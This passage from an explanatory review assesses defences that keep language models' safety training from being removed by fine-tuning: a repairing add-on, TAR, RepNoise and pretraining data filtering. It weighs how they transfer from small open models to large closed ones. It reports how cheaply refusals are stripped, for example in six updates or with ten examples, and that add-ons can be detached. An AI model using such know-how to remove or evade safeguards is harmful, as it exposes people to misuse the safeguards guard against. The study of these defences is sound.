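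They tested it mainly on public models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using 15 benchmarks that cover harmful requests, cybersecurity misuse, refusals of harmless requests and general ability. Across these four areas, eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.2 points lower than that model, and the add-on recovered about 2.3 points, or 55% of the loss. On harmful requests alone, the eight models had lost 4.9 points and gained 8.5 with the add-on, so they ended up safer on average than Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

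These averages depend heavily on two of the eight models, which account for almost 90% of the overall loss. One of the two is the base model, which never had the comparison model's instruction and safety training. Two of the other six already scored better overall than the comparison model before the repair. On Qwen models, the add-on recovered only about 36% of the loss, with a sharper trade-off between safety and usefulness.

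Han and Takahashi don't claim that the repair withstands an attacker who adapts to it. Anyone who has the weights can detach the add-on. They also warn that publishing a safety direction could help people who want to remove it.

### What a closed model's developer could use

Repair suits a fine-tuning service well because the provider could attach the add-on after every job, test the result and keep the direction secret, and the customer couldn't detach it. It would also fix accidental damage, the kind most customers are likely to cause. The main drawback would be extra refusals of harmless requests, so the provider would have to measure those too.

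TAR and RepNoise may also be more useful in a service than in an open release. An attacker with open weights can try different training settings until one defeats the defence, but a provider chooses most of the settings and could pick ones that the defence withstands. The provider also controls the length of the job. Three passes over the insurance company's 5,000 letters, at 32 letters per update, take about 469 updates, so a defence that lasts several hundred might survive much or all of the job. Nobody has published a test of this on a commercial service. Because 100 harmless examples were enough to undo RepNoise, a provider would probably need to run such a test before relying on either method. Mixing refusals into the customer's data is simpler and better supported by evidence.

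Training a very large model with TAR would also take a lot of compute. If each outer update simulates one attack, 750 attacks of 64 updates each come to 48,000 updates without any shortcuts.

If someone steals the weights, the developer no longer controls the fine-tuning settings, and the attacker can remove any add-on. Only filtering the pretraining data offers much protection in that case. Filtering takes little compute, but the developer has to do it before pretraining, and fixing a bad filter could mean training the model again from scratch.

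Filtering also reduces a closed model's usefulness less than an open-weight model's. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a provider could keep the filtered knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get expert answers that an anonymous customer couldn't. This is possible because the model can use knowledge from the prompt, which is a weakness in an open-weight model.

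### From small open models to large closed ones

Almost all the evidence comes from small models. The main results for TAR, RepNoise and filtering come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. SpecDef was tested on models with up to 20 billion, and Han and Takahashi used models with up to 27 billion in a supplementary test. None of these studies tested its defence on a leading closed model.

A success on one of these models is weak evidence that the defence would work on a large closed one. In *TamperBench*, a defence called Booster nearly stopped a weak attack on Qwen3-8B but helped much less on Llama-3-8B, even though both are open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters. Larger models also tend to learn more from the same harmful data, which could make any defence that works by slowing learning fail sooner.

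Filtering may become less effective as models and their training data grow. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on 550 billion tokens. With 10 trillion tokens, a filter that missed the same share of dangerous documents would let through about 18 times as many. A larger model might also learn more from each of those documents, and might work out some missing facts from related ordinary science. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

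Failures of these defences probably carry over to closed models more reliably than successes do, at least when researchers understand why the defence failed. The proof about slowing training applies to most standard model designs of any size, and a defence that leaves knowledge in a small model's weights also leaves it in a large model's. Developers of closed models could therefore use open-weight results to rule methods out, but would have to test any promising method on their own models.

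### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable. The 2024 RepNoise paper counts a defence as viable if breaking it takes more training than the attacker's budget allows. Qi and colleagues accept that defences may make attacks harder in some cases. They also accept that protection against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning would be progress, provided developers claim no more than that.

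For deliberate attacks on refusals, the extra training these methods require of an attacker is too small to matter much. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost most of its refusals in six updates, so requiring seven times as much training would raise that to only 42. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of updates may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the barriers "frighteningly low" and adds that an attacker could get another AI model to help with the engineering.

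The argument is stronger for missing knowledge, because an attacker who wants to teach a filtered model a dangerous subject needs good material on it as well as computing power. Removing refusals, by contrast, can take as few as ten examples. *Deep Ignorance* cites a cost of more than $200,000 for the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests that researchers use as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. The dangerous material itself would probably be harder to assemble, and nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.
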